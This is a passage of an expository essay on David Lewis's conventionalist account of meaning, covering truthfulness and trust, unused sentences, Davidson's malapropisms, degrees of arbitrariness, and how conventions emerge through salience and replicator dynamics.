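One of Lewis's reasons for adding trust was that a community may include people who never speak. In 1969 he had required truthful people to speak at least occasionally. Otherwise, it seemed, someone who had never spoken Finnish would count as truthful in Finnish, and so as a user of it. By 1975 he had dropped this requirement and relied on trust to connect silent people with their own language. Schwarz thinks truthfulness alone could have connected them. Someone takes part in a convention of truthfulness only if she also expects others to be truthful, and people who know no Finnish have no such expectations about Finnish sentences. Schwarz argues that a convention of truthfulness brings trust with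 it in all but far-fetched cases. If so, adding trust makes the listener's part easier to see but changes little.

Lewis's account assumes that people have beliefs and wishes before they share a language, or at least that we can explain those beliefs and wishes without mentioning language. Jackman objects that people who share a language often get their concepts partly from one another. A patient may have beliefs about arthritis, for example, while relying on doctors to settle what arthritis is. If people's beliefs depend on what their community's words mean, Lewis cannot use those beliefs as an independent starting point for explaining the meanings. Donald Davidson went further, holding that creatures must have a language before they can have conventions. Many philosophers still prefer to explain language in terms of thought, partly because nobody has worked out an alternative as precise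 as Lewis's.

### Liars

People lie, exaggerate and doubt each other. The philosophers Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams think it far from obvious that speakers are generally truthful or that listeners generally trust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, discussing Davis, Williams, Max Kölbel and other critics, also describes a problem about motives. Ben's trust gives Ann a reason to be truthful only if she wants him to believe the truth. If she wants to mislead him, the same trust gives her a reason to lie. Keeping right on the road sustains itself because almost nobody wants a head-on collision. Truthfulness may not sustain itself in the same way, because plenty of people want to deceive someone.

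Some lying is compatible with a good deal of trust. Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, recalls his earlier proposal to measure trust in a sentence by comparing how likely people are to utter it when it is true and when it is false. Suppose that the people of a town say "The bridge is down" on 60 of every 100 days when it is down and, to annoy travellers, on 6 of every 100 days when it is standing, a ratio of ten to one. If the bridge is down one day in ten, then over 1,000 days they will say so truly on 60 days and falsely on 54. Nearly half their statements are lies, but anyone who hears the sentence should still raise the probability that the bridge is down from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

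If everyone always lied about the bridge, listeners would eventually learn to take "The bridge is down" as a sign that it was standing. The townspeople would then be telling the truth in a different language, like the sexton and Revere if they had both switched to the opposite code.

A follower of Lewis can add that a liar needs the convention as much as an honest speaker does. If Ann wants Ben to believe falsely that the bridge is down, she has to choose a sentence that means this in the language he trusts. A false statement in Welsh would be no use to her if he knows only English. Expectations about other people therefore explain well why she uses English sentences with their English meanings, but less well why she should be honest. Honesty may depend on other things, such as fear of losing one's reputation, in which case Lewis's convention has more outside support than he suggests.

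### Sentences that nobody will ever say

Lewis remarks that even the worst stylist hardly ever writes a sentence of more than a hundred words. But English puts no limit on sentence length, so all but a finite number of its sentences are longer than a hundred words, or even a million. *On Meaning Without Use* (Keiser 2021) gives an example that anyone can extend by repetition, which begins "I know someone who knows someone who knows someone", continues the same way, and ends with "a very, very, very, very, very stable genius".

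The philosopher Stephen Schiffer pointed out that sentences nobody would use are a problem for Lewis. Suppose a language L agrees with English about every sentence that anyone might use, but assigns wildly different meanings to the rest. Nobody ever utters the remaining sentences, so nobody utters them falsely in either language. English speakers are therefore as truthful in L as in English, and Lewis's convention does not pick out the language they actually speak.

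Lewis first replied with his ratio of probabilities. People may be extremely unlikely to utter a monstrous sentence, but they could still be a little more likely to utter it if it were true in English. John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that the probability of utterance is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Lewis disagreed because he thought a million-word sentence was even less likely to be uttered than a thousand-word one, which would make no sense if both probabilities were zero.

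He abandoned the reply anyway, for another reason. If a speaker uttered an enormous sentence full of nested clauses and cross-references, listeners would suppose he was trying to win a bet, set a record or obstruct a debate, rather than tell them something true. The speaker would be about as likely to utter the sentence if it were false as if it were true, so the ratio would be close to one to one, and listeners would not be trusting in the required sense.

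Lewis's new answer was extrapolation. Use gives meanings to the sentences that people use. Those meanings fix the rules by which English builds sentences and assigns meanings to them, and those rules give meanings to the sentences nobody uses. He had previously avoided this answer because many different sets of rules fit the used sentences equally well. For example, an ordinary grammar of English would still fit every actual conversation if we added a rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great.

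Lewis calls this grammar "bent" and grammars that linguists would seriously propose "straight". Extrapolation means continuing by straight rules. He expects straight grammars that agree about the used sentences to agree about all the others, though he admits that this isn't guaranteed. He also accepts that he can't define a straight rule as one that is easy to state in English, since he is using straightness to explain what English sentences mean.

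Hawthorne and Schiffer did not think this was enough. In 1993 Hawthorne pointed to sentences such as "The number of trees in Canada is odd". *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) includes such sentences among the difficulties for Lewis. The sentence is short and easy to understand, but no listener would believe it on a speaker's word, because the speaker couldn't have counted the trees. Lewis had partly prepared for such cases by allowing the extrapolated rules to correct the meanings of individual sentences when everyone knows that nobody can tell whether those sentences are true. The sentence about trees gets its meaning from the same rules as "The number of chairs in this room is odd", which people do believe when told.

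Keiser thinks the problem of unused sentences threatens every theory that derives meaning from use, and offers a general solution. People are confident that English includes these sentences only because they assume it has a particular grammar that generates them. Keiser argues that on any workable idea of a shared grammar, convention determines the unused part of the language as well. If there is no such grammar, there is no good reason to count the unused sentences as part of the shared language. It is hard to accept that the language excludes a sentence only slightly too long for anyone to bother with, but less strange that it excludes one that would take a year to read aloud.

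### Grammar in the head

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, denies that conventions are fundamental to language, though not that languages involve them. He thinks the proper object of study is a system of rules in an individual's brain, which he calls an I-language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) explains why he sees little use in treating languages like English or Dutch as things outside people's heads. People call some dialects in the Netherlands Dutch for political reasons, though these dialects are closer to those across the German border than to those on the Dutch coast. Serbo-Croatian stopped being one language almost overnight, though hardly anyone had begun to speak differently.

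Chomsky also argues that children could not discover the conventions around them simply by observing adults. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many possible languages, including ones that no human could learn. Children nevertheless settle on roughly the same rules as their neighbours, so he concludes that they must be born ready to acquire only certain kinds of language. If he is right, the range of alternatives to English is much narrower than Lewis's definition of a language suggests, though it still includes languages such as Welsh and Japanese.

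Stephen Laurence has turned this approach into a direct rival to Lewis's theory. On his account, roughly, a sentence means what it does for a speaker because of the psychological processes that speaker uses to assign meanings to sentences. This gives a simple answer to the problem of unused sentences, since the rules in the speaker's head apply to sentences of any length.

The two theories also differ on a case that Schiffer put to Lewis. Suppose the grammar in people's brains were bent, so that it assigned absurd meanings to sentences far too long for anyone to use. Lewis thought straight extrapolation from the sentences people do use would still give the right meanings. Otherwise, he said, anyone who extrapolates to answer a question about grammar would be engaged in "risky speculation about the secret workings of the brain". Chomsky's followers would not take this as a criticism, because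 they think linguistics is largely about how the brain works.

*Language Use Without Conventions* argues that people might use a language without any convention. If French were innate, its speakers would have no alternative to it, but they would surely still be using French. Lewis's definition does seem too narrow to cover every conceivable language, but it is more convincing about the languages people actually have. A theory of the brain may explain how a child can learn any language at all. But to explain why a child in Cardiff says "dog" or "ci" and not "chien", we have to mention what other people in Cardiff say and why it is useful to talk as they do.

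### Mrs Malaprop's epitaphs

Davidson held that people can communicate without sharing a language in Lewis's sense. His best-known example comes from Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, in which Mrs Malaprop boasts to Captain Absolute of "a nice derangement of epitaphs". She means a nice arrangement of epithets, and he understands her, although no convention of English gives her words that meaning.

Davidson describes the exchange with two kinds of theory. The listener's prior theory is how he is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker's words, and his passing theory is how he actually interprets them on this occasion. The speaker's prior theory is how she thinks he is prepared to interpret her words, and her passing theory is how she intends him to interpret them on this occasion.

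| Meaning of "epitaph" | Mrs Malaprop | Captain Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior theory | Epithet | Epitaph |
| Passing theory | Epithet | Epithet |

They understand each other because their passing theories match, but they worked out the match only during the conversation. Their prior theories did not match. Davidson concludes that communication does not depend on a systematic set of meanings that both people share and have learned in advance. The captain gets from "epitaphs" to "epithets" by using ordinary intelligence, for which there are no fixed rules. Davidson thought the same happens with slips of the tongue, unfamiliar names, metaphors and much else. As Lepore and Ludwig relate, he claimed that prior knowledge of conventions is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that this claim, if true, would undermine Davidson's own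 work on language.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches several replies Lewis could make. One is that the captain still trusts Mrs Malaprop. He looks for another interpretation only because he assumes she is trying to say something true and sensible. Perhaps the two are truthful and trusting in the language of their passing theories. This reply is awkward because a convention is a regularity in a population, and their shared passing theory may last for only one sentence.

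A simpler reply is that Mrs Malaprop's remark is an exception that depends on the rule. Captain Absolute can guess what she means because he knows what "epithet" conventionally means, notices that it sounds like "epitaph", and takes "a nice" and "of" in the usual way. If none of her words had their conventional meanings, he could hardly have guessed what she meant. Davidson called knowledge of conventions "a practical crutch" that people cannot in practice do without. He was probably right that they could manage without it on a particular occasion, and that conventions never remove the need for good sense. But a whole population that made up new meanings in every conversation would find it much harder to talk.

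### From sentences to words

Lewis's convention applies to whole sentences. It pairs "The dog is barking" with a set of possible worlds, but it doesn't directly pair "dog" with dogs. That requires a grammar, which lists words with their meanings and gives rules for combining them. People could not learn the meanings of endlessly many sentences one by one, so any language they can use must let them work out a sentence's meaning from its parts. In the miniature language about the bridge, one could add the word "and" with the rule that joining two sentences with it picks out the worlds they have in common. "The bridge is down and it is raining" would then get its meaning from the two shorter sentences and this rule, without a separate convention.

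Different grammars can give every sentence the same meaning while giving the words different ones. Take a language with two names, "Ann" and "Ben", and one verb, "swims". In the obvious grammar, "Ann" stands for Ann, "Ben" stands for Ben, and "swims" applies to whoever swims. In a perverse grammar, "Ann" stands for Ben and "Ben" stands for Ann, while "swims" applies to Ben exactly when Ann swims and to Ann exactly when Ben swims. "Ann swims" is then true if "swims" applies to Ben, which it does exactly when Ann swims. The two grammars agree about both sentences in every possible world, so speakers' truthfulness and trust fit both equally well.

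In 1975 Lewis doubted that there was any objective sense in which a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. His later appeal to straight grammars doesn't remove this doubt, because he used them to settle the meanings of unused sentences, and for that they need to agree only about whole sentences. To speak of the meaning of a single word, we need some further way to choose among grammars. In *Words by Convention*, Leckie and Williams set out a version of the theory on which the right grammar is the best systematic theory among those that generate the language the population uses. The perverse grammar is ruled out because it needlessly complicates the meaning of "swims". Lewis sometimes also preferred interpretations that assign more natural meanings, though Schwarz notes that he usually relied on conventions of use.

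With this addition, "dog" means what it does because the best grammar for the language that English speakers use pairs the word with dogs. "Appropriate" could have meant purple in the sense that English speakers could have had a convention of truthfulness and trust in another language, whose best grammar pairs "appropriate" with purple things.

Davis starts from words instead. He thinks a word has meaning because people conventionally use it to express a certain idea, and a sentence gets its meaning from the ideas its words express and how they are arranged. This makes it easier to account for liars, who express the idea of a broken bridge without believing the bridge is broken. It also helps with sentences that people almost never say seriously, such as Speaks's example, "You are the cream in my coffee". Hardly anyone who hears this comes to believe that someone is literally cream, so a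 convention of trust can't directly give the sentence its literal meaning. Speaks suggests that a follower of Lewis might derive that meaning indirectly, by working out what the words mean from more serious sentences and then combining those meanings.

### When two sounds are the same word

Any account of what a word means must also say when two utterances are of the same word. Leckie and Williams argue that this is harder than it looks. Philosophers have usually assumed that two utterances are of the same word if they have the same spelling or sound. By that test, "realise" and "realize" are different words, and so are the written and spoken forms of "Madagascar". Suppose somebody says "okapi" in a distinctive North Welsh accent only once, while looking at the muddy backside of a zebra. If that pronunciation counts as a separate word, its only use was about a zebra, which is too little use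 to support a convention that it means anything else.

The test also combines words that should be separate. People say "There is a bank nearby" sometimes because they believe there is a financial institution nearby, and sometimes because they believe there is a riverbank. If "bank" were a single word for both, "There are three banks" would be true of a place with two riverbanks and one financial bank, but nobody uses the sentence that way.

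A theory that uses words to explain meanings can't also use meanings to tell words apart without going in a circle. The American philosopher David Kaplan proposed that utterances belong to the same word if chains of intended repetition connect them. Leckie and Williams reply with an example in which Xena says that she is a train engineer, and Zara mishears her and tells everyone that Xena is a drain engineer. Since Zara meant to repeat what she heard, Kaplan's test seems to make "train" and "drain" the same word.

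Leckie and Williams therefore propose that conventions of truthfulness and trust settle which words there are at the same time as they settle what those words mean. Roughly, some utterances of "bank" fit a regular practice of conveying beliefs about money, and others fit a practice of conveying beliefs about rivers. Sorting them into two words makes sense of both practices, while treating "realise" and "realize" as one word makes sense of a single practice with two spellings. Such freedom in sorting utterances risks producing far too many words, but Leckie and Williams argue that Lewis's conditions on conventions already prevent this.

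## What it means to call a convention arbitrary

Lewis's account of meaning depends on the claim that English speakers could have used another language. Almost anything could have been different in some sense, so Lewis made the claim more exact in the fifth clause of his 1969 definition of convention. A convention is arbitrary if people could have followed a different regularity, incompatible with the actual one, that would have sustained itself in the same way.

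For about a decade, the telephone system in Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents soon came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. Lewis points out that ringing back could instead have fallen to the person who received the call, the one whose name came first in the alphabet, or the older of the two. People would have kept following any of these rules once enough others did, because each person does best to ring if they expect the other to wait and to wait if they expect the other to ring.

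When a phone call is cut off, a rule that both people ring back at once would not count as an alternative, because anyone who expected the other to follow it would do better to wait. Saying "hello" is not an alternative to shaking hands, since people can do both. Lewis also denies that Welsh speakers avoid ultrasonic whistles by convention, because no human could speak a language that relied on them. But nobody needs to have tried the alternative. If every country drove on the right, this would still be a convention, because drivers could have kept left.

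### Preferring one convention to another

In his foreword to Lewis's book, Quine called "a certain indifference" the keynote of convention, though he added that this first intuition needed a lot of refining. The people of Oberlin were not quite indifferent, because their rule was slightly more convenient than the others if the original caller still remembered the number, as he might. American drivers have some reason to prefer the right, since their cars have the steering wheel on the left. Traders would rather not use money that is bulky or perishable, but they would accept it if everyone else did. People may prefer the language of their fathers to the language of their conquerors, but Lewis thinks few would give up communication for its sake.

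A small change to the driving game shows why such preferences don't matter to Lewis's condition. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Ben would both rather be in the top left box than the bottom right one. But if both are choosing B and Ann alone switches to A, she and Ben each drop from 1 to 0. So each wants to choose B as long as the other does, and wants the other to choose it too. B can be a convention, with A as its alternative, even though everyone agrees that A would be better.

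Let *p* be Ann's estimate of the chance that Ben will choose A. Her expected payoff is 2*p* if she chooses A and 1 − *p* if she chooses B. She should switch to A only if 2*p* is more than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is more than 1/3. If she thinks the chance is 40 per cent, A gives her 0.8 on average and B gives her 0.6. If she thinks it is 25 per cent, A gives her 0.5 and B gives her 0.75, so she should stay with B, the option she likes less. After years of everyone choosing B, her estimate may well be close to zero.

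The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf distinguishes arbitrariness from indifference. For him, a convention is arbitrary because people would have kept to another one if it had become established, whether or not they care which one they have. An arbitrary convention can therefore be better or worse than the alternatives.

Whether a convention is arbitrary is less clear when one option is far better than the other. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, discusses an objection by Gilbert, using a game in which one way of matching has a payoff of 100 and the other has a payoff of 1. If people settle on the better option, they could have settled on the worse one, but only in a weak sense of "could". We would explain their choice by the payoffs, not by chance. Lewis answered that when an alternative is bad enough, people could not come to have common knowledge that others would conform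 to it, so it is not a real alternative.

By the same calculation, a person in this game should choose the better option if the chance that the other will do so is more than 1/101, or about 1 per cent. To keep to the worse option, each would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the other will too. Strangers could hardly start out with that much confidence, but people who had seen only the worse option chosen for years might have it. Lewis's answer is therefore a better explanation of why a very bad convention is unlikely to begin than an argument that one could not last.

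### Stags and hares

The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that a convention needs an alternative. He argues from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, or small game if each hunts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-person version.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
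| **Ann hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Miller finds it intuitive that hunting stags together could be a convention. He argues that hunting hares could not be one by Lewis's definition, because a person who hunts hares doesn't prefer that the other hunter do the same. If he is right on both points, stag hunting is a convention without a conventional alternative, and Lewis was wrong to require one.

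Lewis had reached the opposite conclusion in 1969 about Rousseau's hunters and the small game, which in his version was rabbits. He wrote that if the hunters always split up to catch rabbits, that is a convention too, since each prefers catching a rabbit to hunting stag alone, which is bound to fail.

The two verdicts rest on different versions of Lewis's definition. He made his remark just after giving the rough version, which requires only that each person prefer to conform if the others do. Hare hunting meets this condition, because if Ben hunts hares, Ann gets 1 by hunting hares too and 0 by going after a stag. The final version requires that everyone prefer that the last person conform. Ben gets 1 from his hare whatever Ann does, so he has no preference about her choice, and hare hunting does not meet this condition. Miller is therefore right about the final wording.

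But that wording makes whether stag hunting is a convention depend on details that seem irrelevant. If a lone stag hunter frightened the hares away, Ben would want Ann to hunt hares with him, and hare hunting would qualify as an alternative. If two people hunting hares got in each other's way, he would want her to hunt the stag, and hare hunting would not qualify. A follower of Lewis could avoid this by requiring only that the alternative be something people would keep doing because they expected others to do it. Hare hunting meets this weaker condition, so Miller's example does not show that a convention can lack an alternative.

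Hare hunting could also persist indefinitely, even if all the hunters prefer stag. Suppose there are ten hunters, a stag is worth 2 to each, and one deserter is enough to let it escape. If Ann thinks each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to stay, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine will stay is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The stag hunt is then worth about 0.77 to her on average, which is less than a hare she is sure to catch.

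### An alternative that nobody knows about

Burge accepts that a convention needs an alternative, but he describes an isolated society whose members don't know of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that arbitrariness lies in the "'logic of the situation' rather than in the participants' psychological life".

Burge considers a convention arbitrary if it arose through historical accident, not through any biological, psychological or sociological law, and if people could have learned, with about the same effort, an incompatible convention that served roughly the same social purpose. The isolated society's language meets both conditions. No such law led the speakers' ancestors to it, and the society's children could have grown up speaking Welsh instead.

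This is closer to Lewis's view than it may seem. Whether another language would have sustained itself depends on what people want and can do, not on whether anyone has thought of it. Without Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, people can be wrong about arbitrariness in either direction. Burge's speakers overlook an alternative. A village might make the opposite mistake and regard boiling its drinking water as a mere local custom, even though people who stopped would fall ill.

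Lewis's clause is about whether an alternative could have lasted, but Burge's condition about historical accident also considers how the actual convention came about. In the game where one option has a payoff of 100 and the other has a payoff of 1, almost any group that started without a convention would settle on the better option. That would be no accident, so Burge might not call the result arbitrary, even though the worse option would also have sustained itself.

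### Four ways for a sign to be arbitrary

When linguists call the word "dog" arbitrary, they often mean that nobody could guess its meaning from its sound, which is a different idea from Lewis's. In *Notions of arbitrariness*, Gasparri, Filippi and colleagues (2022) found that researchers who study human language and animal communication use "arbitrary" in four ways.

| Sense of "arbitrary" | When a sign is arbitrary in this sense | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary, or less so |
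|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Nobody could reliably predict its use from its form alone | The German word "Baum", meaning tree | "Quack" |
| Optional | There is, or was, a real possibility of a different pairing of signs and uses | The American Sign Language sign for a house | A call that a species could not have replaced |
| Dependent on learning | An individual develops it only by acquiring it in some way | The same sign for a house | The calls of squirrel monkeys, which develop even in deaf animals |
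| Unmotivated | No structural pressure or practical benefit favours it | "Twenty" | "Twenty-five", which follows the English rules for naming numbers |

People can disagree about whether the sign for a house is arbitrary because they use "arbitrary" in different senses. The sign imitates the typical shape of a house, so it is not arbitrary in the sense of being opaque. But signers have to learn it and could have used a different gesture, so it is arbitrary in two of the other senses.

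A sign can give a clue to its meaning without resembling what it stands for. English words that begin with "gl", such as "glow", "glare" and "glister", often have to do with light, although the sound is nothing like light. Someone who has noticed the pattern could make a fair guess at the meaning of an unfamiliar "gl" word.

A behavior can also depend on learning without being optional. Gasparri and colleagues imagine a bird called the Flamatross, whose ancestors could learn many sets of songs but eventually all settled on one. Over time the species lost the ability to sing anything else, though each chick still has to learn the songs from other birds. Today's songs are optional only in the backward-looking sense that the ancestors could have settled on different ones.

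Of the four senses, only optionality corresponds to Lewis's condition. Gasparri and colleagues count an alternative only if it is a real possibility given the abilities of the creatures concerned. The signals of actual bonobos don't become optional just because we can imagine bonobos with human minds and hands that invent new signs whenever they like. Lewis's remark about ultrasonic whistles relies on the same restriction. But a sign can be optional without being conventional in his sense. A microorganism might have evolved a different and equally good set of chemical signals, but its signals aren't conventional because it has no expectations about what other microorganisms will do.

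### Quack and coin-coin

"Quack" and its French equivalent, "coin-coin", both sound a little like a duck. The noise gives speakers a reason to choose a word that sounds roughly like it, but it doesn't determine which one. English speakers could have said "coin-coin", and their children would have learned it as easily.

Such links between sound and meaning are more common than linguists used to think. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, reviews evidence that words for round objects tend to contain sounds made with rounded lips, and that English words ending in "-ash", such as "smash" and "crash", often suggest abrupt contact. Children tend to learn words with such clues earlier than others, and the meanings of these words seem to change less over time. People who invent new signals in experiments also produce similar resemblances without being told to.

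There can be a reason even for a word's length. Speakers save effort if the words they use most are short, and across languages common words tend to be shorter than rare ones. For example, "dog", French "chien" and German "Hund" all have one syllable. Learners seem to have noticed this pattern, since they tend to connect long invented words with complicated objects. But the pattern has exceptions. Gasparri notes that "wen", an old word for a cyst, is short and rare, while "happiness" is long and common.

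Most words give little clue to what they mean because the human voice can make only a limited range of sounds, and few things have a sound or shape that it can imitate. A language in which similar words always had similar meanings would also have trouble expressing everything people want to talk about. Gasparri sees actual vocabularies as a compromise between being easy to learn and being able to express a great deal.

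This evidence counts against the claim that a word's form is never related to its meaning, but not against Lewis's claim, because people can have a reason to prefer one word even when others would have worked. A way of dressing or greeting people could also have a practical motive and still be optional.

### More or less arbitrary

If a driving convention had to develop again, it would have about an even chance of coming out the same, but English speakers who had to find a new word for a fork would be very unlikely to arrive at "fork" again. O'Connor thinks that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and that the word could have been otherwise in a stronger sense than the rule of the road could.

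Lewis's degrees of convention measure how fully a population meets the clauses of his definition. In 2019 the philosophers Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman proposed degrees of arbitrariness. On their view, a convention is more natural, and so less arbitrary, if people do better under it than under its rivals, if it is more likely to emerge, or if it is more likely to persist once it has emerged.

The game in which A yields 2 and B yields 1 illustrates all three. A has the higher payoff. To see which is more likely to emerge, suppose that the members of a large population meet at random and gradually copy whoever is doing well. If more than a third of them choose A at the start, people who choose A do better on average, and A spreads until everyone chooses it. If fewer than a third do, B spreads to everyone instead. So A prevails from two thirds of the possible starting points. A is also harder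 to displace once established, because more than two thirds of the population would have to switch to B to overturn it, whereas just over a third switching to A would be enough to overturn B.

These three features don't always go together, but here a larger payoff strengthens the other two. If A's payoff were 50 instead of 2, B would become established from only about 2 per cent of starting points, and even then a similarly small share of people could overturn it by switching to A.

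### Arbitrariness in bits

O'Connor concentrates on how likely each convention is to emerge. Her measure comes from information theory, in which an unlikely event carries more information than a likely one because observers learn more by seeing it happen. The measure is the average amount of information that we gain by finding out which convention emerged:

H(x) = Σ P(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where I(xᵢ) = −log₂ P(xᵢ)

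Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of a particular outcome, I(xᵢ) is the information it carries, and Σ means we add up the results for all possible outcomes. Information is measured in bits. An outcome that was certain carries no information, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

If keeping left and keeping right are equally likely to emerge, each has a probability of 0.5 and carries 1 bit. The measure is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. Now suppose that one convention has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The likely one carries only about 0.0145 bits, and the unlikely one about 6.64. The measure is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. The same method gives these results for other cases:

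| Case | Probabilities | Arbitrariness in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible outcome | 1 | 0 |
| A very lopsided choice | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The game in which A pays 2 and B pays 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.92 |
| An even choice between two options | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| An even choice among six options | 1/6 each | 2.59 |

The measure has no upper limit, because it rises with the number of equally likely options. Basic word order can score at most 2.59 bits, which it would reach if languages were equally likely to use each of the six possible arrangements of subject, verb and object. In a sample of 402 languages, 45 per cent put the subject first and the verb last, 42 per cent use the English order, and none puts the object first and the subject second. O'Connor calculates that the actual distribution scores 1.57 bits. Word order is still quite arbitrary, but something seems to favour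 some orders. One theory is that the common orders spread information more evenly through the sentence, which makes misunderstandings less likely.

O'Connor also applies the measure to a survey of how 185 societies divide work between men and women. Making leather goods scores 0.99, because men do it in about half the societies that assign it to one sex, and women in the other half. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52. Hunting large sea animals scores 0, because only men do it in these societies.

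An alternative may have been possible even where such data give a score of 0. If women had hunted whales somewhere, the arrangement might have sustained itself. The scores also partly reflect history, because neighbouring societies copy one another and related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, so a high score doesn't always mean that societies chose independently. O'Connor acknowledges this and suggests comparing the data with models that leave out such influences.

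She also admits that the result depends on how we describe the options. In her example, two friends choose each week between their two favourite films, *Moonstruck* and *Raising Arizona*. If the films are equally likely, the choice scores 1 bit. If we add a 2 per cent chance that they will sit and talk instead, and divide the rest equally between the films, the score rises to about 1.12 bits, even though the friends' habits haven't changed. O'Connor advises choosing the description that suits the question we want to answer.

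Only an outcome that was certain to happen scores 0, so O'Connor suggests that almost everything is at least a little conventional. This goes too far unless we first check that expectations about other people keep the behaviour going. The measure could be above 0 even for ways of opening stuck jars, which don't depend on what anyone else does. It works better as a supplement to Lewis's condition than as a replacement for it. We can use Lewis's condition to determine whether a self-sustaining alternative exists, and O'Connor's measure to judge roughly how easily people might have ended up with it.

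### What makes a convention natural

Gasparri objects to putting a convention's likelihood of emerging on the same list as its payoffs and stability. Good payoffs can help explain why a convention was likely to emerge, but its likelihood of emerging can't explain why its payoffs are good. He therefore calls a convention probabilistically natural if it was likely to become established, and inherently natural if the behaviour itself has features that favour it.

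One such feature is that the behaviour fits what people are already disposed to do. For example, small children raise their arms to ask to be picked up. The gesture begins as an automatic adjustment to being lifted and only later becomes a signal. Gasparri also allows for other features, including the local environment. People who live where clay is plentiful are more likely to develop rituals with clay objects, even if wooden ones would serve just as well.

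A convention is often natural in both senses, but not always. Gasparri imagines a language whose speakers need a word for a new device that everyone has started to use. A short word would be best for something they will mention so often, but all the short words already have other meanings and they want to avoid confusion. They will almost certainly adopt a long word, which is inefficient. Their choice of a long word is therefore probabilistically natural but inherently unnatural. Which long word they adopt may still be almost entirely arbitrary.

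## How one convention gets established rather than another

The claim that English speakers could have had a different word for dogs is partly about history, which nobody can rerun to check. But we can ask whether chance can affect which convention gets established. Researchers can also give several groups the same coordination problem and see whether they all reach the same solution.

### Noon at Grand Central

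Ann and Ben, the drivers on the narrow road, could not tell from their payoffs alone which side to take. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose. Under their theory, each player in a game as symmetrical as this one chooses at random, so Ann and Ben would crash half the time, though real people often do much better.

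Lewis thought that people first arrive at a solution by chance, by agreement, or because it is salient, meaning it stands out from the others. Once they have used it, it stands out more, because it is what they did last time. As precedents accumulate, everyone comes to expect everyone else to choose it, and it becomes a convention.

Schelling showed how well salience can work by asking people to imagine having to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, without being able to arrange a time or place. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Any other time and place would have worked just as well if the friend had chosen them too. Someone who had never heard of the station could not have chosen it, so what stands out depends on what people know and notice. Hume had already remarked that the choice of a convention often depends on "the imagination, or the more frivolous properties of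 our thought and conception".

Margaret Gilbert objects that salience doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Ann may notice that Grand Central stands out, but this helps her only if Ben will go there, and she can't simply assume that he will. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly asks how it could become common knowledge that people will choose the salient option.

These objections work well against the idea that two perfectly rational strangers could coordinate by salience alone. They are weaker when people know something about each other's habits. In the driving game, Ann only needs to think that Ben is slightly more likely to choose one side than the other. She can form that belief if she has noticed that people tend to pick whatever stands out, even for no good reason. The objections also don't affect Lewis's definition of a convention, because it doesn't depend on how conventions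 begin.

### How a small lead grows

Skyrms thinks signalling conventions can arise without salience. He uses replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population average and declines if it does worse.

Suppose people in a large population meet in random pairs and play the lantern game, with the soldiers equally likely to come by land or by sea. Everyone sometimes sends and sometimes receives. Some people use one lantern for land and two for sea, and the rest use the opposite code, so a pair succeeds only if both use the same code.

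If 60 per cent of the population use the first code, they succeed in 60 per cent of their meetings, while people who use the second code succeed in only 40 per cent. The average success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. To find a code's share in the next generation, we multiply its present share by its success rate and divide by the average. If *x* is the first code's share, its next share is:

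x² ÷ (x² + (1 − x)²)

This gives 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 69 per cent. The first code now succeeds more often than before, so it grows faster. Its share rises to 84 per cent, then 96, then more than 99. Starting at 51 per cent would also be enough, though it would take longer. If the first code had started at 40 per cent, the second code would have taken over in the same way.

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here each code's basin covers half of the possible starting points, and neither code has a feature that favours it. Skyrms concludes that which signalling system people end up with is "a matter of chance, not of salience".

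A fuller model also includes people who always show the same signal and people who ignore signals. Simon Huttegger proved that if the two states are equally likely, the population still ends up with one of the two codes. Roughly, if one signal happens to go with one state a little more often, receivers who act on it do better and become more common, and then senders who use the signal more consistently do better too.

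This can fail if one state is much more common than the other. If the soldiers come by sea nine times out of ten, Revere can ignore the lanterns, always warn about the sea and be right 90 per cent of the time. If the lanterns also carry no information, neither side gains by changing alone, and some populations get stuck there.

The economist H. Peyton Young doubts that the model applies to people. Animals may inherit their strategies, but people usually act on beliefs and desires. Defenders of the model answer that people also imitate successful neighbours and repeat what has worked for them, which can change a population in much the same way.

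### What counts as doing the same thing again

Robert Sugden argues that learning from experience doesn't remove the need for something like salience. The phone calls in Oberlin illustrate why. Suppose Ann has called Ben three times, and each time the line has gone dead and she has rung back. She is also older than Ben, and her name comes first in the alphabet. The fourth time, Ben makes the call, and the line goes dead again.

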